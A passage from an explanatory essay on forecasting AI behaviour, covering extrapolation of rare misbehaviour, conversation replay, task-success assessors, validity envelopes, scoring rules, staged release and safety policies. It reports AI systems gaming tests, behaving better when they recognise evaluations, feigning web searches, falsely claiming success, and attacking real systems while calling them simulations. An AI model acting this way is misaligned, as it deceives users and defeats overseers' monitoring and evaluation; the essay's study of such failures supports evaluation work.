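2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

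The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases would raise the chance to 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries only once would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

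Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these cases, both the forecast and the actual probability were probably tiny, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. This is an advantage because underestimates give developers false confidence.

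These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a system. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast about billions of queries would cost too much.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make test queries realistic is to take them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about which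 tools the model had used. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and, after the release, compared them with the rates the same grader found in real conversations.

When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Both figures cover only the categories where OpenAI could compare the two methods.

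For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their replay forecasts before they looked at the real rates. A much simpler rule, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly moved, which made "no change" hard to beat, as it was for individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it hadn't.

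The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Each case therefore carried 4.4 bits more surprisal for someone relying on the forecast than for someone who knew the real rate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. If the two had matched, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The mismatch, like the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, was a mistake about the test setup that engineers can fix.

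Other limits are harder to remove. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. Old conversations also don't include the new requests people will make of a model with new abilities. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations either. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful to an outside auditor.

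### Systems that recognize a test

Replay also helps with the problem that AI systems can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real ones.

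OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, although a system that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently because of it. Suppose the coding agent cheats in 8% of ordinary runs but in only 1% of the runs it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 99% of tests. The measured cheating rate will be 1.07%, less than a seventh of the rate in ordinary runs. More testing will make the evaluator more confident in this misleading figure, and after 100,000 runs the evaluator will be almost certain of it.

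Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation. An evaluator therefore has to predict both what a system will conclude about its situation and what it will do given that conclusion.

### Predicting success on a single task

Misbehavior rates describe thousands of uses, but a person with one task wants to know whether the system will succeed at that task. Researchers train separate predictors, called assessors, that use information about a task to estimate the probability that a particular AI system will get it right. Assessors reduce surprise by giving different forecasts for different tasks instead of one average, much as knowing which tasks allow test editing lets people make separate forecasts for the coding agent.

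In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built an assessor based on what each task demands. They wrote 18 rating scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with most ratings between 0 and 5. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

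For example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the forecaster can explain why: the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. To make actual forecasts, the researchers trained a program on all the ratings together, plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

The assessor's forecasts were graded partly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect ranking scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5, as would forecasting from each model's average score alone. The assessor averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not trained on, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were left out of its training. A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts from the text of the question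 matched the assessor on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to their data, because the twenty benchmarks they used don't cover every combination of demands and include few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the same work, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The page may have confused accuracy with GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 but doesn't measure the share of forecasts that were right. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

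Agents are harder to forecast than models answering questions. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to rank 5,230 agent tasks by difficulty before anyone ran them. Their best method's ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with the real order when the method had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when it hadn't. They also showed that AUROC can overstate how well a method predicts difficulty. Giving every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because the calculation includes each agent's known strength and stronger agents tend to succeed more often.

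Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a related problem in programs that monitor an agent and warn that it is going to fail. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A forecaster that ignores the runs and predicts each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it gets 0.5, because every attempt receives the same forecast.

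Someone who knows only that half the runs succeeded has an expected surprisal of 1 bit per run. Knowing the task reduces this to 0.47 bits. The rest is uncertainty about whether a particular attempt will fail, which early warnings have barely reduced. Within a task, monitors that saw only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. They would need to score roughly 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping bad runs early to be worthwhile. So a developer can use current predictors to decide which tasks to give an agent, but not when to interrupt it.

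Asking an agent whether it succeeded doesn't reliably prevent surprise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in some settings. Confident closing remarks easily misled the language models that judged the records, and a simple word-counting program detected false claims much better.

### The validity envelope

A forecast for each task is most useful when someone can refuse the tasks that are likely to go wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions under which a system will foreseeably work its validity envelope. Formally, it is the largest set of conditions that meets two requirements:

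- average success within the set ≥ ω
- average error of the forecasts within the set ≤ σ

The user chooses ω and σ. For the self-driving car whose trips depend on how winding the road is, the envelope would be roughly the straighter roads.

The paper describes a test in which GPT-3 models put messy data into a standard format. An assessor estimated the chance of success for each request before the model saw it, and refused the request if the chance was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Among the requests that remained, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 69%. A stricter cutoff would avoid more of the remaining failures, but it would also refuse more requests that the model would have answered correctly.

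For the coding agent, the obvious envelope is the 9,000 logged runs with locked tests, in all of which the agent was honest. But if the developer requires honest behavior in 99% of runs, the formal definition also permits a worse envelope that adds 113 runs with editable tests, where the agent cheats 80% of the time, because the overall average stays above 99%. A developer who cares about every kind of task should set the requirement for each kind separately.

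An envelope depends as much on the predictor as on the system. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the two as a pair, based on how many tasks the pair must refuse to keep errors below a chosen level. A developer can improve the score by building a better predictor or a system whose errors are easier to predict.

### More predictable systems and what they cost

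Better forecasting removes the observer's errors but does not change the entropy. To reduce the entropy, or the error that even the best feasible predictor would make, developers have to choose or build a different system.

Making a system more predictable can be worth some loss of performance. Suppose one system gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and nobody can tell in advance which ten it will fail. Another gets only 80 right, but its 20 failures are all on a kind of task that users can recognize and avoid. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses five, the first system scores 40 and the second scores 80, because users don't give it the tasks it would fail. If a mistake loses only half a point, the first scores 85 and the second still scores 80. In this example, the predictable system is the better choice whenever a mistake loses more points than a correct answer gains.

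A choice like this came up in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which programs navigated a simulated world. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, so some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

Simplifying a system doesn't reliably make its failures predictable. A program that labels every photograph "cat" is very simple, and its output is easy to predict. But predicting when it will be wrong requires working out which photographs show cats, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

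Two proposals are more promising. One is to penalize a model more heavily in training for errors on easy tasks, so that it fails where people expect it to. The other is to train it to decline tasks beyond its ability. Both would reduce the mismatch that Vafa and colleagues found between what people expect of a model and what it can do. Both could also have drawbacks. For example, a model that declines hard tasks will decline some it would have got right.

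Reducing avoidable surprise need not make a system less original. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants something it couldn't have written itself, and it wouldn't need the model if it could predict every sentence. It does want to know that the speech will follow the outline and won't offend anyone. A system can reliably meet those requirements even when its sentences are unpredictable, just as a club player can foresee a grandmaster's win but not the moves. Originality and predictability conflict only when the developer makes the output safer by making it more uniform.

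### Staged release and incident reports

None of these methods covers behavior nobody has listed, in conditions nobody has tried, and no theory guarantees what a large neural network will do in those conditions. Developers can still test the system under as many conditions as possible and then let a small number of people use it under supervision.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more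 of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that early use reveals things tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards will catch the next surprise, because OpenAI tested them on the kind of failure that had prompted the safeguards and reported no figures.

Staged release makes the first surprise less harmful, though no less surprising, and shortens the time developers go on making the same error. Developers can partly calculate how large each stage can safely be. If 10,000 uses produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of producing none. A developer who then allows 100,000 uses should be prepared for up to about 30 incidents, and one who goes straight to 10 million for up to about 3,000. If a single incident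 would be a catastrophe, even the first stage may be too large.

Incident reports let other developers test for behavior that surprised one company. Researchers in digital evolution rarely published their surprises, so each group had to discover the same kinds of loophole for itself. To be useful for forecasting, a report also has to state how much people used the system, because thirty incidents in 10,000 uses is a much higher rate than thirty in 10 million. The count is still a minimum, since developers can report only the incidents they notice.

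### Why vague forecasts score badly

An observer can also avoid nasty surprises by never making a definite prediction. Someone who says that the coding agent "might cheat" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Requiring a recorded probability prevents this, but the observer can still answer 50% every time and never face more than one bit of surprisal per forecast.

On average, though, a proper scoring rule penalizes the vague forecast. If the true cheating rate is p, the expected Brier score (squared error) of a forecast q is

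p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the rate, and it grows as q moves away from the true rate in either direction. The table applies the Brier score and surprisal to four ways of forecasting the coding agent's behavior, using the rates in the developer's log. Lower values are better on both measures.

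| Forecast of cheating | Highest surprisal on any run | Expected surprisal | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% if the tests are editable, otherwise 0% | 2.32 bits | 0.072 bits | 0.016 |
| 8% on every run | 3.64 bits | 0.402 bits | 0.074 |
| 1% on every run | 6.64 bits | 0.545 bits | 0.079 |
| 50% on every run | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.250 |

The forecaster who always says 50% has the mildest worst case but by far the worst average, worse even than that of the overconfident observer who says 1%. The forecast in the second row, 8% on every run, is vague in a less obvious way. It is correct as an average, but its expected surprisal is more than five times that of the forecast that distinguishes between tasks. A scoring rule therefore rewards people for finding out which tasks are risky as well as for getting the overall rate right.

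After one dramatic failure, though, the person who said 50% will look wiser than the person who said 8%.

### What developers have committed to

Forecasting is hardest for systems that nobody has trained yet, and developers' safety policies could require such forecasts. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, which influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

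Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a finished model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, even though this is easier than predicting what the next model will do.

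The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, acknowledges these limits. It says the company cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Instead of fixed tests, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This is more flexible, but such an argument is harder to score because it can be persuasive without containing any probabilities.

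In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues propose an approach that is easier to check. Developers would publish the rates of misbehavior they expect before a release, then compare them with the real rates afterwards. However, the study's method needs a finished model to write the replies, so it can't help developers decide whether to train one.

In one place, Anthropic's policy lets a forecast alone trigger a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research can apply if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause. But the definition doesn't state how probable the doubling has to be to count as expected, so two people at the company could both put the chance at 40% and disagree about whether the threshold had been met.
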